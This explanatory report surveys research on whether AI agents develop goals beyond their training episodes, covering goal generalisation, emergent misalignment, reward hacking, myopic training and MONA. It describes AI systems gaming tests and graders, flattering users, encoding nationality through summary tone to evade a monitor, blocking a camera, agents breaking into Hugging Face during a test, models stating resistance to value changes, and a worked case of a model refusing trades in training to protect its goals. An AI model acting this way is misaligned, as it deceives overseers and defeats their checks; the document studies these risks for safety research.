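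The agent learned to collect shields in 25-step episodes and kept doing so well past the 25th step, but this doesn't have to involve any concern for the distant future. The agent could see the grid and its stock of shields but had no clock, so step 26 looked much like step 25. An agent that always planned for just the next 25 steps would also keep collecting shields. To test whether the agent cares about anything beyond that window, an experimenter would have to make it choose between gains within the window and gains after it.

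More varied training also worked in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. Agents trained on normal levels ran to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed in the middle. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random in the last fifth of each training level, the agents learned to go for the coin wherever it was. In both games, the remedy was to train agents in situations where the intended goal and its rival require different actions. For goal horizon, one such situation is the room with the savings box, which takes a coin now and returns more after the episode.

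### How early goals shape later ones

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from an agent's training history what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Their agents receive a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and have to reach an object in it, such as a red cross. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. Episodes last at most 200 steps.

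The target objects came in three colours and four shapes, and twelve agents each learned to pursue one of the 12 combinations. Brown and Young then made copies of these agents and trained each copy on one of eight targets, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

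Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

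A target's shape usually influenced later choices more than its colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black was the least. An agent that had learned to value a feature in the first stage still valued it after the second stage, even if the second target didn't have it. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new features of the second target.

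Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. Instead of following the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network, they simulate training on just 10 numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The simulated training raises these until the current target is worth 1/τ, where τ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their targets. If features don't affect one another, the value of each feature of the target increases by

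Δvᵢ = (1/τ − v) · sᵢ² / Σsⱼ²

Here v is the target's value before this stage of training, sᵢ measures how salient feature i is, and the sum covers all the target's features.

Suppose 1/τ is 5, and a shape is salient enough to take four fifths of any increase while the colour takes one fifth. Starting from zero, the simulation gives these values:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross in total | Black cross in total |
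|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.2 | 1 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.8 |

After learning about the red cross, the agent already values the black cross at 4. The second stage of training has to add only 1, and most of that goes to the cross shape, so the agent learns almost nothing about black and still values red. If the agent reached one of the two crosses, that cross would be the red one about 69 per cent of the time, even though the agent was trained on the black one most recently.

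The full method also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It used 57 fitted constants to cover 298 agents, some of which had trained with an irrelevant object in the maze, and predicted their choices better than any alternative Brown and Young tried. When they fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence and used a single learning algorithm and type of task, so the particular ranking of shapes and colours may not apply elsewhere.

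All training and test episodes had the same 200-step limit, so the experiment can't show an agent coming to care about outcomes further in the future. It does suggest that a long-term goal might survive later training. Ngo hoped that teaching obedience a fifth of the way through training would work much better than teaching it near the end. The persistence of early values gives this hope some support, but it also suggests that a company that lets a long-term goal develop may find it hard to remove afterwards.

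The method also suggests a way to test whether goals lose their time limits. Training a bottling manager to value "crates before six o'clock" involves two features, crates and a deadline. If the network learned about deadlines as weakly as the maze agents learned about black, it would attach nearly all the value to crates, and crates at seven o'clock would keep most of their value. Nobody seems to have measured how salient a deadline is to a network, and it might be very salient in tasks where missing it reduces reward.

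### Narrow lessons that spread through language models

Developers often adapt a language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples show one narrow kind of bad behaviour, the model may start to misbehave in unrelated areas too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions that don't involve code.

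The broad misbehaviour largely disappears when the examples present the same insecure code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The model therefore seems to learn something about the kind of character who would write such code, as well as the code itself.

Experiments in the same paper support this explanation. A small set of directions in the model's internal activity, a *persona subspace*, was present before fine-tuning and common to four unrelated kinds of bad example. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment, which rose to 45.4 per cent the more strongly they were added. Removing the same directions from the parameter updates barely reduced misalignment,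 to 26.6 per cent.

If this explanation is right, fine-tuning makes the model act more like a character from its earlier training text, rather than extending a small goal step by step until it covers everything. This is the imitation route to long-term goals, started by accident. A bottling manager fine-tuned on a few falsified stock records might start to behave like a fraudster in general. The fraudsters in its earlier training text may have had five-year plans, even though none of the stock records involved a plan longer than a day.

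Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour spread broadly but unevenly across test questions. A model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well-behaved its answer would be afterwards, so part of the pattern comes from the original model. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong examples of a model learning the narrow lesson equally well with less broad misalignment.

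The kind of misbehaviour that fine-tuning produces also depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice directly recommend harmful things. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, and compares each set of bad examples with a similar harmless set. Without these comparisons, researchers could mistake faults the model already had for effects of the fine-tuning. According to the paper, researchers still disagree about why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects, so the persona explanation is only one candidate.

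Learned cheating can also spread from one task to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers trained a model to exploit one kind of flaw in how its work was scored, then measured how often it exploited other kinds. Training it only to game code tests raised its rate of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

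*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar spread between programming tasks. Models that had learned to cheat in one environment also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They cheated less often on harder problems from LeetCode, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of cheating successfully on them. During training, the models' real performance stopped improving or fell around the time they began to cheat.

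These experiments show that training can change what a model aims at in areas far from its examples, but they don't measure how far ahead it aims, and none of them establishes a long-term goal. Flattering a user and gaming a test both earn their reward by the end of the response, so a model that cares about nothing later would have the same reason to do them. The control-seeking behaviour after training on insecure code sounds more like a long-term goal, but a model that writes about gaining control may be stating an ambition without pursuing it. A better test would check whether a model consistently gives up something it wants now for more influence later, across different situations.

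A narrow aim can also have large effects. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An agent with that aim doesn't need to care about anything that happens after it gets its score. So the attack, though serious, isn't evidence that the agents had long-term goals.

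### How language models weigh the present against the future

In 2022, researchers looked for signs of longer horizons in language models, including those trained on ratings of whole answers. They tested for *steering*, in which a model turns a text towards a particular kind of continuation. For example, a model that changes the subject when a conversation is becoming offensive might be choosing its words to influence the rest of the conversation.

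But steering can also come from prediction alone. If the prompt describes the model as an inoffensive AI assistant, the most likely next words are those such an assistant would write, which lead away from offensive topics. A model that predicts only the next word would therefore steer the same way as one that plans ahead. The researchers recognised this problem and proposed tests without such prompts. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because developers routinely use reinforcement learning to reward whole responses. This training should lead a model to plan within a response, but such planning doesn't show that the model has goals that extend beyond it.

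Economic questions offer the model an explicit trade-off. *LLM economicus?* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models valued sums of up to $1,000 that would arrive after delays of between one month and 50 years. The researchers fitted the answers to a *hyperbolic* discount curve, which many studies have found in people:

U(x, d) = x / (1 + kd)

Here x is the amount of money, d is the delay, and a larger k means less patience. All the tested models discounted later money more steeply than people do.

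*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and various larger sums up to 60 months later. For each delay, the researchers found the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000, for instance, the model would be giving later money half its immediate value. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve, which reduces the value by the same percentage each month, poorly. Larger models' answers tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better. The main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

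The paper takes this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, since hyperbolic curves flatten out at long delays. But the shape of a curve doesn't determine how steep it is. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.1 per month values money due in five years at 14 per cent of its immediate value, while an exponential discounter who takes off 1 per cent a month values it at 55 per cent. The hyperbolic discounter becomes the more patient of the two only at much longer delays, which the experiment didn't include.

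In the same paper, the researchers also measured how strongly a model preferred one outcome to another, then how much it would dislike a future in which that preference was reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept major changes to their values. They at least stated a concern about something that would happen after the conversation. But the paper says the results don't indicate that current models actively resist such changes, and answering a question about them has no consequences for the model.

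A 2026 comparison of models with people gave the opposite result. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models' discount rates were below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human rate of about 0.013. If these are daily rates, as is usual for this questionnaire, people would value $100 due in 30 days at about $72 today, and the models at $87 or more.

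The two experiments used different models, sums and delays, so the contrast with the 2024 result doesn't show that models suddenly acquired long-term goals. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the models' patience was unstable. Asking them to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Their most informative test offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. When a prompt said that only results within the next one to five years mattered, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The researchers focused on the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which chose the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared, and changing the size of the larger sum made almost no difference, so the near-even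 split didn't come from weighing the options and finding them equally good.

Of the 30 models in this test, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that stopped working at longer time horizons. A model may therefore give patient answers to the questionnaire but be poor at applying a time horizon to a decision.

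Rios-Sialer and colleagues also applied a simple classifier to the small model's internal activity at one layer, and it distinguished short-term from long-term content with 99.2 per cent accuracy. The activity clearly contained information about time, even though the model failed the deadline test in about half of cases. When the researchers added an artificial signal at an earlier layer, the odds that the model would favour a long-term completion over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. A stronger signal made its writing worse. The experiment suggests that researchers can change how a model weighs time, but it doesn't show where that weighting came from.

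These measurements are limited evidence about the bottling manager because the money was imaginary and the models had read a great deal of human writing about saving and investing. Even a stable preference for later money could come from imitating sensible financial advice. To show that a preference grew out of short training, researchers would have to measure it before and after that training and check whether it affected choices with real consequences for the task.

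### What a direct test would need

In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith suggests studying the ingredients of scheming separately: situational awareness, goals that extend beyond the episode, and performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power. Studying goals in models without situational awareness helps because a model that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to hide its goals.

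*Scheming AIs* points out that researchers would also have to know how long the incentivised episode is. This requirement rules out two apparent positive results, the population-trained learners of Krueger and colleagues and the robot that hopped for a million steps. In both cases, training could favour behaviour for its effects beyond the nominal episode.

A clean experiment could use the coin room. The developers would train an agent on ten-minute episodes with ordinary reinforcement learning, reset everything between episodes, and count no rewards or estimates from after the reset. They would not select agents by their results over several episodes, and they would leave the savings box out of training.

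For the test, researchers would switch off learning and introduce savings boxes with different returns. The agent would first need a chance to find out how the boxes work without being rewarded for using them. If it then refused to save one coin for a return of 5 but accepted a return of 20, it would be valuing a later coin at between 1/20 and 1/5 of a coin now. Varying the delay would show how quickly this value falls with time.

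Using the box wouldn't prove that the agent cared about later coins, because several other explanations would predict the same behaviour:

| Other reason for using the box | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The agent puts coins into anything with a slot | Offer an identical box that returns nothing |
| It expects the coins back before the episode ends | Show it clearly when the episode ends and when the box pays |
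| It had long-term goals before this training | Test a copy from before the training |
| It imitates people who save | Use an agent that has never learned from human text |
| It thinks the experimenter wants it to save | Vary what the experimenter appears to want |

Refusing the box would also be ambiguous, because the agent might not understand that later coins exist or might be unable to plan that far ahead. The researchers could check this by rewarding a copy of the agent for using the box. If the copy learned to use it after very little training, the original probably had most of the necessary skill but lacked the motive. They could also train comparison agents on hour-long episodes in which saving increases the reward, to confirm that the test detects a long horizon when there is one.

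The study would need many agents, because a single agent's result might depend on chance or on details of the room. Researchers could follow Brown and Young's design, but vary the length of the training episodes (one, ten or a hundred minutes) and the visibility of the deadline instead of the colours and shapes of targets. If goals usually stay within the episode, agents trained on longer episodes should have longer horizons. If goals lose their time limits by default, even agents trained on one-minute episodes should save for the next day, at least when the deadline was hard to see.

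Developers could then use the same agents to test whether the penalties for waiting that Carlsmith proposes keep a goal short-term in new situations. In the coin room, they could penalise the agent for using savings boxes until it stopped, then give it seeds that cost a coin each and grow into coin trees after the reset. If the agent planted them, the training would have taught it to avoid boxes without removing its interest in later coins.

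## Ways to keep an agent's horizon short and what they cost

Developers can use *myopic training* instead of penalising an agent whenever it acts for the future. Myopic training reinforces each action only by immediate feedback, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. A bottling manager trained this way gets no credit for what it does at noon to help crates leave at one o'clock.

If the feedback counted only the crates that left in the same minute as the action, the manager would never learn to order glass. Somebody therefore has to score each action on how useful it is likely to be later. An engineer might immediately give an order for glass a high score because the plant would otherwise run short by the afternoon. Researchers call such a score *approval*, and Paul Christiano described agents guided by approval in 2014.

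Some supporters of myopic training hoped it would produce *myopic cognition*, in which an agent chooses actions without weighing their later consequences. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that there is little reason to expect this.

### Why short-sighted training can produce long-term planning

Ngo's argument uses the *optimal Q-function*, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to discover which actions lead to high totals. Suppose instead that an overseer already knows the totals and gives the agent Q(s, a) as immediate feedback for each action.

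In the nozzle example, skipping the cleaning gains the manager 10 crates but loses 100 when the nozzle clogs 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the clog counts as a loss of 60.5 crates, so the overseer scores skipping at −50.5 and cleaning at 0. The manager learns to clean, even though the algorithm optimizes only the current step's score. On an unfamiliar machine, the manager can predict its score only by working out whether skipping a job will cause trouble later. Myopic training with this feedback therefore rewards long-term planning just as ordinary training does.

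The conversion also works in the other direction. For any approval function M, there is a reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal under ordinary training:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all actions available there. If the manager has skipped the cleaning and can no longer prevent the clog, the best approval it can get at the next step is −61.1. The formula then gives −50.5 + 0.99 × 61.1, or about 10, the number of crates that skipping gained immediately.

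Rohin Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training isn't particularly likely to produce myopic cognition. They disagreed about whether it is worth using anyway.

Ngo thought that myopic training made supervision much harder. AlphaGo's developers only had to tell the program whether it had won, and it learned from that which moves had helped. Scoring each move immediately would have required them to understand its advantages, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, when an agent sends an email, a supervisor in ordinary training can wait for the reply before deciding on a reward, but a supervisor in myopic training has to judge the email immediately.

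A compromise, which Ngo called semi-myopia, is to wait until the end of the task and then score each action separately. This gives the supervisor more information. But if the manager's first ten actions mislead the engineer into thinking the plant is doing well, the engineer will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce the deception.

Evan Hubinger pointed out that Ngo's argument doesn't cover agents that learn by imitation. If the manager is scored on how closely it matches what the engineer would have done, nobody has to evaluate the consequences of its actions. Ngo accepted this, but didn't expect imitation to be competitive with other methods.

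### Small mistakes in approval and in reward

Shah's main argument for myopic training is that small mistakes by the people giving feedback can encourage catastrophic behaviour when the feedback is a reward, but are unlikely to when it is approval. His example was a program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles instead of racing because its automatic reward function rewarded it for doing so. A person asked to approve of each action would not have approved of the circling.

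A fault in the score can be worth far more under ordinary training than under myopic training. Suppose the bottling plant has a loose panel that adds 5 crates to the score whenever the manager presses it. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing it every minute for ever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.99), or 500 crates. Ordinary training would favour a manager that gave up as many as 495 crates to reach the panel one step later. Under myopic training, the fault is worth only 5 crates, and only once the manager is at the panel. Before that, the fault has no effect unless the engineer approves of going there.

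Ngo replied that a useful approval function would bring the danger back. For example, a supervisor who approves of an agent's actions whenever they seem likely to lead to more berries will approve of gaining power, because power leads to more berries. Shah said the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo answered that a supervisor who noticed this could also penalise it in an ordinary reward.

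They also disagreed about how people judge actions. Ngo thought people mostly think in terms of outcomes, so approving an action would amount to forecasting its outcome and scoring it. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted they reach that judgment by predicting the results. Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorem, added that many separate approvals would have to fit together before they rewarded a dangerous plan. Ngo didn't consider them separate, because each is based on the same forecast.

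He illustrated this with an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans a bestseller containing propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, and if the imagined propaganda is persuasive, the supervisor gives the paragraph a higher mark. A supervisor who can't imagine the book in that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but also can't reward plans that depend on such details, like a plan to build a rocket, which requires the right nuts and bolts months before anyone uses them.

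How much myopic training helps depends largely on whether the overseer is more capable than the agent. Shah thought it plausibly could be, because other AIs could help it, for example by arguing for and against an action. He agreed that if the agent were more capable, myopic training would be little or no better at making it generalise correctly. Shah's argument seems strongest for mistakes like the loose panel, where the route to the reward looks pointless to anyone watching, and Ngo's for work that the overseer can't follow without seeing the result.

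### How MONA trains an agent

Shah later worked with colleagues at Google DeepMind on a practical version, *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). It aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, even when the overseer can't recognise the strategy.

In bootstrapping, the algorithm adds its own estimate of later rewards to the immediate reward, so any trick that pays off later will raise an action's score. MONA replaces that estimate with the overseer's approval:

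rᴵ + rᴬ

Each action is scored by its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action led to. The agent still carries out the whole task. The developers then split the record into single steps, add the approval for each one, and update the model as if each step were a separate episode. A reward at step 10 therefore can't reinforce what the agent did at step 1.

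The researchers prove that an agent trained in this way has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. The manager still has a reason to flatter the engineer who is judging its present action, but not to spend the morning preparing a trick for the afternoon unless the preparation itself earns approval.

They also prove that MONA can improve on imitation. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert. With perfect approval, based on the best possible policy, the agent will behave optimally, as in Ngo's equivalence. The rule that approval must not depend on observed outcomes protects against reward hacking.

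### What happened in the MONA experiments

In the programming experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write ten tests for a problem and then write a program that passed them. Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, less a small penalty for length. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

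Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the program passes 60 per cent of them, while easy tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, the two methods give test-writing the following credit:

| Tests | Weighted rating | Program's score | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

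Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA slightly favours the thorough ones. The real experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs of each method. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, often all with the same answer, and programs that did little more than return that answer. These programs had a higher measured score than MONA's but did worse on separate high-quality tests.

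The result depends on easy tests being rated at least slightly lower. In an interview with Filan, David Lindner, one of the researchers, said that the rating model probably rated more comprehensive tests somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He agreed that if easy and thorough tests earned the same rating, MONA would not push the model away from easy ones. The outcome would then depend on which kind the model already tended to write. The team did not run an experiment with equal ratings.

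In a second experiment, on hidden messages, the model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

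The model given ordinary training exceeded that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then to base its decision on the tone of the description. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, involves a longer sequence of actions on a 4-by-4 grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step, in episodes of up to 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole, which earns nearly 2 points.

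The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked, using an exact planning method. When it looked only one step ahead and the approval came from a policy that behaved as intended, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Hacking became more common as the number of steps increased. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors it performed well without hacking over a range of horizons. Without any approval, it also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

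The researchers then repeated the test with neural networks. Ordinary training produced camera-blocking in two of three runs, while MONA produced the intended behaviour. MONA also corrected an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. The correction took about as many steps as training a new agent.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

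MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Telling a user what they want to hear is also a one-step hack. The researchers consider such hacks easier to detect than multi-step ones, provided the steps are small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

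Each step must also be too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Lindner suggested letting an agent work on a research task for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. Nobody knows how short a step would have to be for a very capable agent.

Even perfect myopic optimisation can't rule out every long hack, because the first move in one might happen to look good for other reasons. A shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower total reward either. The researchers give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. They also note that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

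The main drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies its overseer can't appreciate. The researchers' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan thought this was less of a problem than it sounds, because the commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it. Recognising a good move is easier than inventing one, and Lindner thought a team of expert judges could train an agent well beyond human level. Filan proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's estimates as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

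In 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought people could still correct after noticing a hack. Lindner said the team had hoped to demonstrate it in realistic settings but had not managed to. Collecting the approval would be expensive, although he thought MONA might need less training data because agents find good first steps more easily.

### When outcomes get into the approval

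How overseers decide what to approve largely determines how safe and capable a MONA agent will be. According to the MONA paper, the safest option is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but then they can only approve plans that they could carry out. Alternatively, they can judge how useful an action would be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, they can let the agent finish the task and base their approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

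Seemingly reasonable compromises can fail. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing the approval for each summary on the decision of a separate model that no longer learned. The model being trained then had no future self to cooperate with, but it soon learned to influence the other model's decisions through the tone of its summaries, and it went back to signalling nationality.

A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. Filan said the danger lies at a middle level of knowledge, where overseers can tell that an action will lead to a good result but not that it will use bad means. Overseers would have no reason to approve the action if they knew less, and would object to it if they knew more. Lindner thought this middle level was less likely than either extreme when people make the judgements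 themselves.

Filan's harder example was an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a company with instructions to make a profit. The overseer may correctly expect the company to make a profit but not foresee how. A bottling manager that hires a debt collector on commission raises the same problem. A ban on creating optimisers would be hard to apply because so many ordinary arrangements count as optimisers.

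A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reproduces the gridworld experiment and extends it to learned approval. It describes the choice of approval as an open problem, because MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on what the agent achieves.

### Long episodes and short episodes with long-term aims

MONA combines a short-sighted algorithm with far-sighted approval. Carlsmith discusses a very similar combination as a possible source of long-term goals. He compares two ways of getting an AI to do long-term work and thinks each makes a beyond-episode goal more likely.

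One way is to use long episodes. Suppose the bottling company trains its manager on month-long episodes. Training then directly penalizes the manager for ignoring consequences up to a month away, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about the following year. Within the month, though, a manager that wants reward already has some of a schemer's motives. It would have a reason to help seize control of the scoring system if that would increase its reward three weeks later.

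Carlsmith also expects training on month-long episodes to build habits that would help a model pursue a goal about the distant future. The manager will be used to thinking about delayed consequences and will predict them better. If a long-term goal needs many such habits, training on long episodes will already have built some of them. He also has a hazy intuition that a model that cares about a whole month is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future than one that cares about five minutes. He admits that he can't justify this, and it isn't clear that five minutes is a simpler limit than a month.

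Long episodes take too much time when the goal is several years away. A company that wants to maximise next year's profit can't train an AI through thousands of real years, but it can use short episodes and score them on forecasts of that profit, as the engineer did with future crates. If the AI comes to want the profit itself, the company has deliberately produced a goal that outlasts the episode.

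In this second case, the evaluator's question, rather than the length of the episode, limits how far ahead the AI has to think, and the evaluator might ask about three years or thirty. Forecasts are also less exact than results. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but not whether it will also harm other people, whereas somebody who waited three years could see both. Carlsmith worries that such evaluators will find it harder to tell which long-term goal they are teaching. They might want an AI that pursues profit honestly but be unable to check whether honesty is part of its goal.

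This concern applies to MONA too. The method removes a reason for the manager to learn tricks whose benefits come later, but it doesn't ensure that the manager's goals are short-term. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to offer the manager choices between approval now and crates later.

### Offering an agent the wrong trade

Carlsmith suggests using such choices in training as well as in tests. The savings box is an example, because training penalises the agent for using it. Developers can also penalise any other behaviour that neglects present reward to influence the future. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this approach while a model doesn't yet know it is in training, but he is unsure whether the choices would be varied enough to remove long-term goals reliably.

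A model that understands its training can defeat the method by refusing the trade. Suppose a model values later coins as much as present ones, so a box that returns 3 coins for 1 offers it a gain of 2. It also expects that using the box in training would weaken its interest in later coins and so cost it 10,000 coins after deployment. If q is the probability that it is in training, refusing is better for it whenever

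10,000q > 2

That is true if q is above 0.02 per cent. The model therefore leaves the box alone and scores 10 coins, just as an agent that doesn't care about later coins would, and the developers have nothing to correct.

The developers could make the offer more tempting. If the box paid 1,001 coins for 1, the model would refuse only if it assigned a probability above 10 per cent to being in training. But such a generous offer looks more like a test, which would raise that probability. Timing is also difficult with language models, because they can learn how training works from their pretraining text before anyone trains them to act as agents. An agent trained from scratch in a simulator would suit this method better.

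### Earning a billion dollars one step at a time

Developers could avoid some of this risk if short-horizon AIs could do the long-term work people need. Carlsmith thinks they often can, especially in AI safety research. An AI can look for bugs in a program, run a brief experiment or draft a paper under fairly frequent supervision, without any goal about what happens next year.

His most demanding example is a person who wants to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but doesn't know how. The person asks an AI for a plan and then for the next step as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward for its current proposal. It can work out an adequate plan but isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward.

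Suppose the AI could propose a fraudulent investment scheme, a sound but unexciting business, or an unusual business that would earn the billion. The person could not have thought of the unusual business, but after studying the proposal can see that it is legal and likely to work. Because the person rewards only good proposals, the AI gets the most reward by making that one. The next month, it does the same with the next step. Carlsmith suggests that it may be better to think of such an AI as a series of agents, each concerned only with its own proposal, than as one agent that lasts all year.

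The example depends on people being able to recognise a good plan they could not have produced, so *verification* must be easier than *generation*. It will fail if the AI can persuade the person to reward a bad plan. Carlsmith points out that the AI would then produce a plan that looks good but doesn't work, rather than one designed to help AIs take over. This is some comfort, but a persuasive plan can still do serious damage by accident.

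Carlsmith lists other reasons for pessimism. Some tasks that matter for safety may be too hard for people even to check, and developers may not know how to build an AI with only short-term goals. A powerful short-term AI might be easy to turn into a long-term one. Companies may also find it cheaper to train long-term AIs directly, and demand for long tasks gives them another reason to do so. Carlsmith considers all these concerns fair but still thinks the step-by-step arrangement can be quite a bit safer than giving an AI the billion-dollar goal.

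### Where the long-term planning goes

Some people doubt that this arrangement removes the danger. In a discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, one participant objected that if short-sighted reasoners together solve a far-sighted problem, either they weren't really short-sighted or they have combined into a far-sighted reasoner.

The objection is right that the long-term planning still happens. In the billion-dollar example, the AI may think a year ahead to find a proposal that the person will like, so its planning horizon is long. But the person supplies the long-term goal by deciding what to reward, so the person, rather than the AI, has to care about next year's outcome and judge whether each step serves it.

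Suppose an engineer carries out a six-year plan for the bottling plant by asking an AI for one proposal a day, and the AI's goals do stay short. If the engineer loses interest in the third year and stops asking, the plan ends, and the AI has no reason to prevent this. An AI manager that wanted six years of crates would have a reason to keep the engineer involved or to carry on alone.

The difference could disappear without any change to the AI. Suppose the engineer gets tired of reading proposals and writes a short program that asks the AI for one every minute, picks the one that a second AI predicts will ship the most crates over six years, and carries it out. The system now pursues a six-year goal without a person judging each step. If the program also trains the first AI on how many crates eventually leave the plant, the result is ordinary long-term reinforcement learning.

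Restrictions on building long-term agents would have to cover systems like this. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed mandatory reporting and controls on the production of *long-term planning agents*. They argued that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal this. They therefore concluded that developers should not be allowed to build these more capable agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to do so.

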